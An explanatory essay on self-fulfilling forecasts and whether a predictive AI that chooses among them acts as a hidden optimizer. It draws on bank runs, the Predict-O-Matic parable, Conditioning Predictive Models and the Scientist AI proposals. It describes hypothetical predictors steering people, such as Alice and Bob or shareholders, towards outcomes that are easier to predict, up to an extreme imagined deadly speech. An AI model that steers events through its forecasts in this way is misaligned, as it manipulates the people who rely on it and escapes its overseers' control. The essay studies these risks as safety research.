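# Does choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts turn a predictor into an optimizer?

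## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people hear it and act on it. Economists and sociologists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s, mostly in connection with prices, elections and banks. The forecasts have since become important in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, because some researchers there want to build very capable systems that only make predictions and never act. People would still act on those predictions, and sometimes several different predictions would each come true if the system announced them. Some writers conclude that the system must then choose among futures, much as an agent with goals does.

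### Predictors and how engineers train them

A predictor (some authors say "oracle") is a system whose only task is to estimate how likely things are. For example, a program might estimate a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Its task does not include causing or preventing rain.

Engineers make most modern predictors by machine learning. They start with a program that has a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, and they collect past cases with known outcomes. For each case, the program assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and a formula called the loss penalizes the mismatch between forecast and outcome. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the actual outcome, in units called nats. When a program gives rain a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.22 nats if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't.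 The training procedure then calculates which direction to move each setting to reduce the loss, moves it a small step that way, and goes on to the next cases.

The logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of the days that look like today. A forecast of 0.3 then has an average loss of 0.61 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.1. This calculation holds only because the forecast has no effect on the rain.

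Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Someone who wants a forecast can then ask whether a certain bank will fail this year and see how probable the model makes the answer "yes". Strictly speaking, this is a prediction about text, so a model trained only on optimistic press releases would give optimistic answers. Companies also train their products further, partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and many of those products now carry out long tasks on their own. The pre-trained model is closer to a pure predictor than these products are.

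Pre-training uses text that people have already written, so no forecast the model makes at that stage can change the right answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction* that the standard theory of machine learning likewise assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the source of the data. They call predictions that influence their own target "performative". Any forecast that reaches people who can affect the outcome may be performative.

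### How a forecast alters its subject

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) contrasted predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect its orbit, with a rumour that ruins an invented bank. The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. People queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm more people, and the bank fails within two days. It had been solvent and would have lasted for years without the rumour. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022) reports that the number of American banks halved in three years during the Great Depression, in many cases because of runs.

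The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 how sensible depositors can ruin a sound bank, and Dybvig (2022) revisits the reasoning in his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*. A bank lets its depositors withdraw at any time, but it has lent their money to slow projects. A half-built shopping centre will repay its loan when it opens but would fetch very little if sold today. The bank can therefore meet ordinary withdrawals, but it cannot pay everyone at once. A depositor who expects the others to stay calm has no reason to withdraw money she does not need. If she expects them to rush, she rushes too, because the bank will be empty if she waits. Either expectation, once everybody shares it, leads to the behaviour that makes it correct. Diamond and Dybvig deliberately assumed that the bank's loans carry no risk, because the failure of a bank with bad loans needs no theory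 to explain it.

A trusted forecaster can have the same effect as the rumour. If it publishes a high probability that the bank will fail, and depositors read it, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the failure. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, identifies such cases by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, which is true of the bank but not of the comet. Biggs also reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases in which the people involved misread the cause, as when depositors conclude that the bank was doomed all along. Merton's definition likewise begins with a false belief. A predictor need not make either mistake, because it can allow for its readers' response and publish a number that is accurate given that response. Most of the difficulties discussed below involve accurate forecasts of this kind.

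Self-fulfilling forecasts occur in practice as well as in parables, but they are hard to identify outside experiments because a forecast that caused an event looks much like one that only foresaw it. Biggs describes an experiment in which listeners were more likely to download a song from a website if they believed that other users liked it. For real bank failures, the evidence is indirect. Economic historians check whether a bank's finances and the shocks it suffered can explain its collapse, and a self-fulfilling panic becomes plausible when those factors cannot explain it.

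Some forecasts make themselves wrong. In a footnote, Merton calls this counterpart to the self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the everyday example of traffic. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

### The reaction curve and the self-consistent forecast

In all of these cases, if a predictor announces a probability *p* for an event, the event then happens with some probability *g*(*p*), given how people respond to the announcement. The function *g* is the reaction curve. The table gives three examples with invented numbers.

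| Announced probability *p* | The comet returns on schedule | The road jams | The bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The comet's curve is flat. The road's curve slopes down because a warning sends drivers elsewhere, and the bank's slopes up. Public policy can change a curve. Dybvig thinks government deposit insurance is probably the most effective remedy for bank runs. Depositors who know they will get all their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so a gloomy forecast loses most of its effect and the bank's curve flattens.

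A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct once the predictor has announced it. In notation,

*g*(*p*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call such a *p* a fixed point of *g*. For the comet the only self-consistent forecast is 0.99, and for the road it is 0.5. The bank has at least two, 0.1 and 0.9.

It is not obvious that a self-consistent forecast must exist. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Correcting the forecast for this effect does not seem to help. Suppose the forecaster announces a 0.9 chance of a jam on the road in the table. Drivers stay away and the true chance falls to 0.1. The forecaster corrects the figure to 0.1, the drivers come back, and the chance returns to 0.9. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic by economists Emile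 Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, describes this endless regress as the original reason for thinking correct public prediction might be impossible.

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper on election forecasts, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast, without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil drawing of a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal. The reaction curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal at some point, and the forecast there is correct. For the road, that point is 0.5, which the cycle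 of corrections skips over.

Without continuity, a self-consistent forecast may not exist. If every driver switches roads when the forecast reaches 0.5, so that the chance of a jam is 0.9 for any forecast below 0.5 and 0.1 for any forecast at or above it, then no forecast equals the resulting chance of a jam.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even where a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may never find it, because doing so requires knowing the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe the announcement. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since removed much of this worry by proving that learning algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes, however the forecasts influence those outcomes, if the predictor may draw its forecast at random from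 several candidates. Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be very poor, matching the odds exactly while explaining none of the variation in what happens. The forecast of 0.5 for the road, for example, is correct but doesn't help a driver.

The 1954 theorem does not determine how many self-consistent forecasts there are. A continuous curve that slopes down can meet the diagonal only once. One that slopes up can meet it several times, and curves slope up where people do as they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits", and gives bank runs and traffic jams as the typical cases. When several forecasts would come true among trackers, accuracy alone does not determine which one to give.

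### Why build a system that only predicts

The hope behind predictors comes from a worry about agents, systems that act on the world to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people cannot write down everything they want an agent to avoid, so a capable agent may follow its instructions literally in ways they would hate. An agent with almost any goal also has reason to keep itself running and gain power, since both help it achieve the goal. The paper therefore proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. Scientists could use it to speed up research. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will do harm, with the action allowed only if that probability is low enough.

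Predictors are appealing because they can reduce their loss just by modeling the world more accurately, whereas an agent that falls short of its goal has a reason to act more forcefully on the world. A more capable predictor should then be more accurate without being more dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues expect their system to become safer as it gains computing power.

Recent versions of the proposal explicitly separate prediction from planning. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a Predictor with no goals inside a separate program, the scaffold, which receives the task, makes the plan and proposes actions such as installing a software patch. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds that the Predictor must never receive the consequences of its own forecasts as a training signal.

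Performative forecasts, which affect the outcomes they predict, make it harder to separate predicting from acting. The people who propose these systems recognize this. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI whose election forecasts sway the election. Influence alone is perhaps no objection, since people consult forecasters in order to act on what they learn. The problem arises when more than one forecast would prove accurate if issued.

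Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will influence how much money and effort go into the company. A forecast of 0.1 would be correct if announced, and so would 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 would be too, but only precariously. Nothing in the founder's question favours one figure over another, yet the company will probably fail if the oracle announces 0.1 and probably succeed if it announces 0.9. Heitzig holds that "choosing among them is an act", and that a system able to make such choices could come to bend them towards outcomes it happens to like. But a die also lands on one of several faces, and we don't consider that an act, so it is an open question whether giving one of several self-fulfilling forecasts is an act.

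## The argument to be judged, and the stories that make it

Some writers argue that giving one self-fulfilling forecast rather than another is an act, and they have made their case mostly through stories. One is about a quarrel in an AI laboratory, another about a machine that answers any question about the future, and another about a share price. The stories rest on different assumptions, so it helps to state the argument in general form as well.

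### A quarrel in the laboratory

The most concise version of the argument appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. Its writer later withdrew it after finding a mistake in how it described training, but the other versions share most of its steps.

Engineers connect a predictive model to a video camera in an AI laboratory and train it to assign probabilities to what the camera will record next. Researchers there ask the model, for instance, how a new line of research or a hiring decision would turn out, and they act on its answers in view of the camera. A powerful enough model would learn that its forecasts have these effects and would account for them in its predictions.

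Such a model can be accurate only if its forecast is self-consistent. In a setting this complicated, several forecasts will probably be self-consistent, and they are likely to score differently, since some futures depend more on chance than others and some take more computation to work out. The writer concluded that the model would output whichever forecast scored best. Although the engineers trained it only to predict, it would behave like an agent, because its forecasts would steer the laboratory towards the futures that are easiest to predict.

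Two colleagues in the laboratory, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. Bob asks the model what Alice will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him in public, he starts spreading rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will back him on an important issue, he decides he was wrong about her and tries to make peace, and she backs him.

The story gives no probabilities, but invented ones show how the scoring rule could determine whether Alice and Bob become enemies. Suppose Alice denounces Bob with probability 0.95 if the model announces 0.95, and with probability 0.2 if it announces 0.2. Either forecast would be correct. The average logarithmic loss is 0.20 nats for the forecast of 0.95 and 0.50 nats for the forecast of 0.2, because a 95 per cent chance is closer to certainty. A model that always gave the forecast with the lower loss would turn the two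 into enemies. It would make them friends if the forecast of peace had the lower loss.

In the writer's extreme case, a vastly superhuman predictor finds a speech that leads everyone who hears it to repeat it and then kill themselves, or to do something else entirely predictable. The writer was not sure such a speech could exist. But a complicated world probably has very many self-consistent forecasts, and a powerful search for the best-scoring one could turn up something extreme. The writer expected similar trouble in larger AI systems that combine a predictor with a separate part that picks actions. The actions depend on the predictions and affect what the predictor sees next, so the predictor could draw the whole system towards predictable situations, even ones that serve the system's goal badly.

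The story leaves out how the model would compare the two futures. Each day the model makes one forecast, Bob reacts to it, and the loss depends on what Alice then does. Nobody observes the loss that the other forecast would have produced. The conclusion needs some process, either in training or inside the model, that makes the comparison.

### The argument in five premises

Without Alice and Bob, the reasoning runs as follows.

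1. The forecast affects the outcome it is about, and the predictor allows for that effect.
2. Several different forecasts would each come true if the predictor announced them.
3. Something settles which of them the predictor gives.
4. Whatever settles it systematically favours some outcomes over others.
5. A capable system that systematically favours some outcomes is an optimizer, and a dangerous one.

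Premise 1 is that a prediction affects the outcome and that the predictor allows for this effect. The rumour about Merton's bank meets only the first condition, because it affected the outcome but the people who spread it did not adjust it for the reaction it would cause. A predictor allows for its effect only if the number it announces already takes the readers' response into account, or if a process of correction brings it to the same number.

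Premise 3 is hard to deny for any predictor that answers with a single figure. The tie-break, which settles which forecast it gives, may be a rule an engineer wrote, a by-product of training or a random draw. A die has a tie-break in this sense, since something about the throw determines which face lands up. But a fair die favours no face, so premise 4 is false of it.

Whether a tie-break favours an outcome can depend on how the question is phrased. For Heitzig's founder, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 were all correct forecasts of her startup's success. If the oracle always gives the lowest self-consistent probability, it will answer 0.1, and her company will probably fail. Had she asked how likely the company was to fail, the same rule would have given 0.1 for failure, and the company would probably have succeeded. So the rule favours failure only if people usually ask about success.

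Scoring on outcomes may not separate the founder's futures either. Heitzig writes that a predictor whose score depends on what happens can, "at least in principle", lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. For this founder the average loss is 0.33 nats at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the score doesn't favor her success over her failure. The loss at 0.8 is higher, at 0.50. If the gloomy forecast were 0.02 instead of 0.1, its loss would be 0.10, and a predictor that gave the lowest-loss answer would sink the company.

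Premise 5 also contains two claims, that the system is an optimizer and that it is dangerous, and one can accept the first without the second. Here, an optimizer is a process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some measure, and an agent is an optimizer that does this by acting on the world. A tie-break that always made companies slightly more predictable might fit the definition of an optimizer and do little harm. The danger depends on which outcomes the tie-break favours and how much the forecasts can influence events.

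### The Predict-O-Matic

The best-known story is *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which Abram Demski published on the same forum in October 2019. It is about a forecasting machine that ends up interfering with the world, although its makers want only accuracy. Most of it is conversation between characters who disagree about what the machine will do. An intern argues that many predictions would come true if made, so the machine will have to choose among them somehow. For example, if it forecasts that stocks will rise, they will rise.

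A mathematician in the story is less worried, because training adjusts the machine's output after each result to be more like what happened, whereas reinforcement learning would strengthen whatever earned a reward. A machine that only adjusts towards past results may never arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast, and could cycle between forecasts or wander instead. Demski did not confidently endorse any character's view, and meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them had got it right. The parable is therefore better evidence that such a machine might behave in many ways than that it would behave in any particular way.

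Two days later a forum user, John_Maxwell (2019), replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* to an argument made by an engineer in the story. In John_Maxwell's account, the engineer reasons that the machine's answer is what it expects to observe, so the probability of the observation given the answer is the probability of an event given itself, which must be 1. Every forecast would then look certain to come true from the machine's point of view.

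John_Maxwell objects that the machine cannot know its answer while it is still working it out. A machine-learning program that receives data about itself looks for patterns in them as in any other data, without recognizing that the data describe the program itself. John_Maxwell calls such a predictor a dualist and expects predictors to be dualists by default. The post contrasts this with a famous stock analyst who believes that Acme's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, lowering the price and making the forecast wrong. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. John_Maxwell argues that plain prediction doesn't include this extra search.

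In the comments under the post, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, pointed out that machine learning favours simple models. A model that represents itself would need two copies of the same information, one to make predictions and one to describe the thing that makes them, and using one copy for both would be simpler. Demski answered that a predictor could have good, if imperfect, guesses about what it is about to say. Demski also distinguished two designs. If a system explicitly searches for self-consistent forecasts, selecting one gives it "handles" on the world, and somebody has to deal with the selection, if only by making it random. A system that doesn't search has no such handles, but it may still drift into self-fulfilling forecasts or keep giving forecasts that fail.

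John_Maxwell partly accepted that drift was possible a month later, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). Suppose the operators keep asking the same question, and each time the predictor has learned its previous answer and can forecast how people will respond to it. Its answer changes each round until it settles. In the earlier bank example, announcing 0.5 leads to a 0.6 chance of failure, so the next forecast is 0.6. Announcing 0.6 raises the chance again, and the forecast climbs to 0.9, provided no other self-consistent forecast lies in between. The predictor reaches this self-fulfilling forecast without any model of itself.

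Premise 1 is therefore easier to satisfy than the dualist post suggested. But drift gives less support to premise 4, because where it ends depends on where it starts and on how the readers react. The bank in this example moves towards failure because the first forecast was 0.5, and failure and survival were never compared.

Readers can also picture the machine in the parable learning in different ways, which explains part of their disagreement over it. Early in an exchange with John_Maxwell, another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that they had been imagining different machines. John_Maxwell had in mind a model trained on a fixed set of past cases, while Finnveden had in mind one that forecasts the real future and learns from what happens next, so its forecasts can affect the results it is judged on.

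### The share-price forecast

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a very capable language model as a predictor, by giving it some text and asking what would follow, and lists ways this could go wrong. In one example, people train a model on past share prices and news articles, then ask it for the price of a share a year from now. They intend to trade on the answer, and the model's picture of the world includes that fact. It could then forecast a fall, which would cause a sell-off and so an actual fall.

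The example describes training more carefully than the laboratory story does. The model learned from historical data that its own forecasts never influenced. Training therefore favored neither accounting for the influence of its forecasts nor ignoring it, because the data contain no case in which one of its forecasts should have affected the outcome but did not. How the model will behave when its forecasts do affect outcomes depends on how it generalizes, or extends what it has learned to new situations. Hubinger and colleagues note that the training text probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, so a model could learn to do the same.

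They also say in a footnote that they do not assume models will generally try to maximize their accuracy. They think a model might plausibly do so, and that a model maximizing some other, unknown measure would be even more dangerous. They have in mind a model that makes each forecast as accurate as possible and never spoils one forecast to make a later one easier. Even this model would have an incentive to find a forecast whose announcement makes the result nearly inevitable, like the 0.95 in the quarrel between Alice and Bob. It could also gain from a forecast that is not exactly self-consistent but makes events easier to predict.

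Hubinger and colleagues argue that the danger begins with the selection itself, because the model would be choosing its outputs to influence the world. It would be doing so towards a result nobody asked for, using a standard nobody fully understands. They add that highly predictable worlds are not generally good.

The share-price story shows why people might carry out a forecast they dislike. Shareholders as a group want the price to rise, but each of them, told that it will fall, does better by selling before the others do. A single shareholder who ignores the forecast loses money, whereas Bob could have ignored the model and asked Alice what she was planning. Where people can refuse, a self-fulfilling forecast would have to look good to its readers. Hubinger and colleagues expect a different problem there, because people are poor judges of complicated, distant futures.

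The share price example is convincing as a case where any of several forecasts would come true, at least if many investors follow the forecaster. It doesn't explain why the model would forecast a fall rather than a rise. That claim rests on the general argument about accuracy, and the example gives no odds to show which forecast is easier to get right. It also leaves out the investors who never see the forecast or don't believe it, some of whom would buy once the price looked too low.

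### What the designers of Scientist AI concede

Some researchers who want to build pure predictors accept a good part of the argument, though they have the most reason to resist it. In the 2025 paper that proposes Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues discuss how agency might appear in a system that only answers questions. An obvious route is a system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since making the world more predictable might be a good way to do that. But they also consider a deployed system that only tries to give correct answers. They imagine cases where several predictions would each be correct once made, with the AI "effectively getting to freely choose which of these self-fulfilling prophecies to provide". They conclude that some of their warnings about agents could in principle apply to their predictor too.

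They reply that Scientist AI would learn from a fixed collection of data, without contact with the world outside the computer, so nothing in training would reward it for bringing about one future rather than another. Their 2026 successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, adds that an honest predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing them for those effects. The paper calls such a predictor disinterested, meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

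If this works, it removes one source of systematic favouritism, but it does not determine which forecast the system will give, even if the system is honest, because 0.1 and 0.9 are both honest answers to Heitzig's founder. The word "freely" in the 2025 paper could mean only that accuracy leaves the answer undetermined, in which case the answer might depend on chance or on the wording of the question. The argument requires a stronger meaning, that the system's answers lean towards the same kind of outcome from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues accept that several forecasts may be correct and that the system will give one of them, but they do not accept that a system trained as they propose would lean in this way.

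## Find every forecast that would come true

Whether several forecasts would each come true depends on how people respond to them, so premise 2 holds for some questions and fails for others. The founder and her startup make a convenient first case, because Heitzig gives her investors' response as an exact formula. If the oracle announces a probability *p* of success, the startup then succeeds with probability

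*g*(*p*) = *p* + (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9)(α*p* + β), where α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

Nobody measured this curve on real investors. Heitzig chose the numbers to make the story concrete, which also makes it easy to check.

### Three answers for one startup

The formula adds a correction to the announced probability, so a forecast is self-consistent when the correction is zero. The correction is a product, which is zero only when one of its factors is zero. The first three factors are zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The last is zero at −1/3, which is not a probability, so the founder's question has exactly three self-consistent answers.

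| Announced probability *p* | Resulting probability *g*(*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

Any forecast between 0.1 and 0.8 turns out too high. A forecast between 0.8 and 0.9 turns out too low, but by less than half a percentage point. Every forecast from 0.78 to 0.91 would come true to within half a point, and someone who watched a thousand such startups could not tell that it was off. The oracle therefore has more choice than the count of three suggests, with one narrow option near 0.1 and a range of hopeful ones.

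### Which answers survive revision

Suppose the oracle repeatedly revises its forecast to match the chance of success that its last forecast produced. Near a self-consistent forecast the curve is almost straight, so if the forecast is off by a small amount, the resulting chance of success is off by about that amount times the slope.

At each self-consistent forecast, only one term of the derivative is nonzero, which makes the slope easy to calculate. At 0.1 the slope is 1 + (0.1 − 0.8)(0.1 − 0.9)(0.1α + β), or about 0.49. The same calculation gives 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. An announcement of 0.12 therefore leads to about 0.11, then 0.105, and so on down to 0.1. Near 0.9, each revision reduces the distance to 0.9 by about a fifth. Near 0.8, each revision increases the distance from 0.8 by about a sixth. So 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, and 0.8 is unstable.

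In general, a self-consistent forecast is stable if the slope at that point lies between −1 and 1. The road in the first section has a slope of exactly −1, so its forecasts alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever without settling on 0.5 or moving further from it.

The oracle needs a first forecast to revise. Heitzig supposes that the startup would have a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gave no forecast, and uses that as the starting point. The successive forecasts are 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and they continue towards 0.1. If the oracle starts at 0.85 instead, its forecasts rise towards 0.9, taking eleven revisions to reach 0.89. The unstable answer is the boundary between starting points that lead down to 0.1, such as 0.79, and those that lead up to 0.9, such as 0.81.

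Stability matters only if the oracle revises its forecast. If it announces 0.8 once and makes no revisions, the investors respond to 0.8 and the forecast is as correct as either of the others.

### A procedure for other questions

The same steps work for any yes-or-no question. The forecaster estimates the reaction curve, finds every point where it crosses the diagonal, and uses the slope at each crossing to decide whether that point is stable.

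To find the crossings, one can calculate *g*(*p*) − *p* at many closely spaced values of *p* and look for changes of sign. For the startup, someone who tried only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would see a single change of sign, between 0 and 0.25. They would miss both hopeful answers, because the curve rises above the diagonal at 0.8 and falls below it again before 1. A continuous curve normally crosses the diagonal an odd number of times, since it begins on or above it and ends on or below it, so anyone who finds exactly two crossings has probably missed one.

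If the curve slopes upward throughout, stable and unstable crossings alternate, so an unstable answer always has a stable one on each side. Economists find the same pattern in models of people whose choices depend on what they expect others to choose. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) describes this pattern as well understood when everyone is drawn towards others' choices. If that influence is strong enough to create an unstable equilibrium, there are at least two stable ones. When some people are drawn to a choice and others are repelled by it, their responses can undermine each other so that no stable equilibrium exists.

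### Questions with one answer, or none

Premise 2 is false for many questions. If the curve's slope is below 1 everywhere, so that raising the forecast by ten points always raises the chance of the event by less than ten points, the question has only one self-consistent forecast. Two self-consistent forecasts, say 0.3 and 0.7, would require the curve to rise by 0.4 as the forecast rose by 0.4, which is an average slope of exactly 1. The startup's curve doesn't meet this condition, because its slope reaches about 1.33 for forecasts around two thirds.

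A similar threshold applies when several predictors affect one another. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study learning systems that retrain on data their own forecasts have altered. They record in a matrix how far a change in each system's forecasts can shift every other system's best response, and from it they calculate the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one equilibrium, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. For example, if four predictors form a ring and each influences only the next, with a strength of 0.6, the factor is 0.6 and there is a single equilibrium. An earlier test, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared influences, gives 1.2 and so can't establish this. If the factor is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but there aren't necessarily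 several equilibria.

The theorem is less reassuring when the slope is only slightly below 1, because a predictor then still has some choice in practice, even though premise 2 is strictly false. On a straight line through 0.5 with a slope of 0.95, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. But announcing 0.4 leads to 0.405, and announcing 0.6 leads to 0.595, so a predictor could give either and almost nobody would catch the error.

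At the other extreme, some questions have no self-consistent answer because the curve jumps, as on the road where every driver switches at the same forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses an example in which the event is certain to happen if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and never happens if it is higher. A predictor that retrains on its latest result alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it instead forecasts the average of all past results, and the first result was 1, its forecasts run 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on. No single forecast is right, but the forecasts approach 0.5 and the event happens about half the time.

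Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this without assuming anything about how people respond. It applies to any learning method whose total loss over a long run is nearly as low as that of the best fixed model chosen afterwards. If an operator keeps all the models the method produced and picks one at random for each forecast, no single alternative model would do better on the outcomes that follow.

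Jumps also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. A jump can remove the self-consistent forecast only if it goes downward past the diagonal, as it does here, where students just above the cutoff don't get the help. If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, a self-consistent forecast exists however many jumps the curve has.

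In these cases the argument does not apply, because there is no set of self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold (the program around the predictor) would release a forecast only if the predictor would still endorse it after accounting for the effect of the release. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes of forecasts that meet this condition, "Several such fixed points may exist, or none at all".

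Finding even one self-fulfilling forecast can be difficult when a predictor must forecast many linked quantities, such as the prices of a thousand shares. A computer can check the whole range from 0 to 1 for a single probability, but a thousand probabilities have far too many combinations to check. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the influence of the forecasts passes the threshold of 1, even slightly, finding a self-consistent answer is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game between several players. Computer scientists doubt that there is any fast way to do that. The proof concerns the worst cases, so a particular market might be much easier. Still, it counts against assuming that a very capable predictor could find every self-consistent forecast.

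### Arriving at an answer without looking for it

The founder's slide from 0.40 towards 0.1 is an example of the drift that John_Maxwell described, in which a predictor reaches a self-consistent answer just because people keep asking it the same question. John_Maxwell adds in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* that two predictors could do this together even if neither knew anything about itself. Suppose one website gives the startup a 0.40 chance. A rival site allows for the effect of that figure on investors and publishes 0.31, and the first site responds with 0.23. Neither site considers the effect of its own forecast, yet together their forecasts fall in the same steps as the single oracle's.

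Demski gave a more personal example in the comments under John_Maxwell's earlier post. A man often asks the machine what he will do next, and he often does what it predicts if he can see how. Its predictions make him a little more regular, so its next predictions are more confident, and those make him more regular still. Demski said that the man and the machine together effectively carry out an optimization, even though nobody is aiming for a self-consistent forecast.

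A predictor that foresees the process may also "jump ahead", in Demski's phrase, and give the final answer at once. The founder's oracle would then give 0.1 on the first day, and she would never see the figures in between. John_Maxwell is more hopeful, since a sufficiently detailed forecast, unlike a bare probability, would describe the whole slide and so give people a chance to prevent it.

Drift can only end at a stable answer, so it will never take the founder's oracle to 0.8. As long as the oracle announces probabilities, whether it ends at 0.1 or 0.9 depends on where it starts. But Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter under the same post, described a machine whose drift always ends in the same place. It names one outcome, A or B, instead of giving a probability. When it names A, A happens 99 per cent of the time, and when it names B, B always happens. The machine doesn't take the effect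 of its announcements into account. It learns how often each outcome occurs and names that outcome at the same rate. If it names B half the time, B happens 50.5 per cent of the time, so it starts to name B slightly more often, and the share keeps rising until it names only B.

Kosoy's machine ends up at the outcome that follows its announcement more reliably, even though it never compares the two outcomes. This is the kind of systematic lean that premise 4 requires. But the lean is weak, since halving the share of A would take 69 rounds even if the machine fully relearned the frequencies after every round. The result also depends on conditions staying fixed for a very long time, and a real startup that has lost its investors may not be able to win them back when the forecast improves.

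### Why the curve is hard to estimate

All of this assumes that someone knows the reaction curve. In practice, as with Alice and Bob, nobody sees what the other forecasts would have produced, so the data contain only one point on the curve for each case.

Even a long record of forecasts about many companies generally isn't enough to fill in the rest of the curve if the predictor always gives the same forecast for the same facts, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. Suppose a predictor rates each startup's accounts from 0 to 1 and announces the rating as the chance of success, and the forecasts prove accurate at every rating, so that startups rated 0.3 succeed 30 per cent of the time. If the accounts determine success and investors ignore the forecast, each startup has a flat curve and only one forecast that would come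 true. If investors follow the forecast blindly and the accounts are irrelevant, any forecast would come true. Both explanations fit every case in the record. Perdomo likewise warns that an observer of such a record might conclude that the forecasts have no influence and that the predictor is merely very good.

The clearest remedy is to vary the forecast at random, so that similar companies receive different figures. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this with American census records of people's incomes, to which they added simulated effects of the forecasts. They trained a model to predict income from a person's details and the forecast that person had received, then tested it on people who had received forecasts from a different predictor. Including the forecasts made the model's predictions worse when the original forecasts contained no randomness, but let it predict well under the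 new predictor when they had been partly random. However, a bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk would have to charge some customers more at random, and the researchers note that regulation is an obstacle to this.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise changing a predictor gradually and distrusting conclusions about forecasts far from those it has already given. This is sensible for avoiding harm but works poorly for finding every self-consistent answer. An oracle that had settled at 0.1 and cautiously tried 0.08 and 0.12 would measure a slope of about 0.49. A straight line with that slope crosses the diagonal only at 0.1, so the oracle would conclude that 0.1 was the only answer.

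Even random trials in the right range might not show whether the two hopeful answers exist. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the startup's curve lies less than half a percentage point above the diagonal, and if it were half a percentage point lower throughout, both answers would disappear. Telling these two cases apart with reasonable confidence would take about 23,000 comparable startups, all given a forecast near 0.855.

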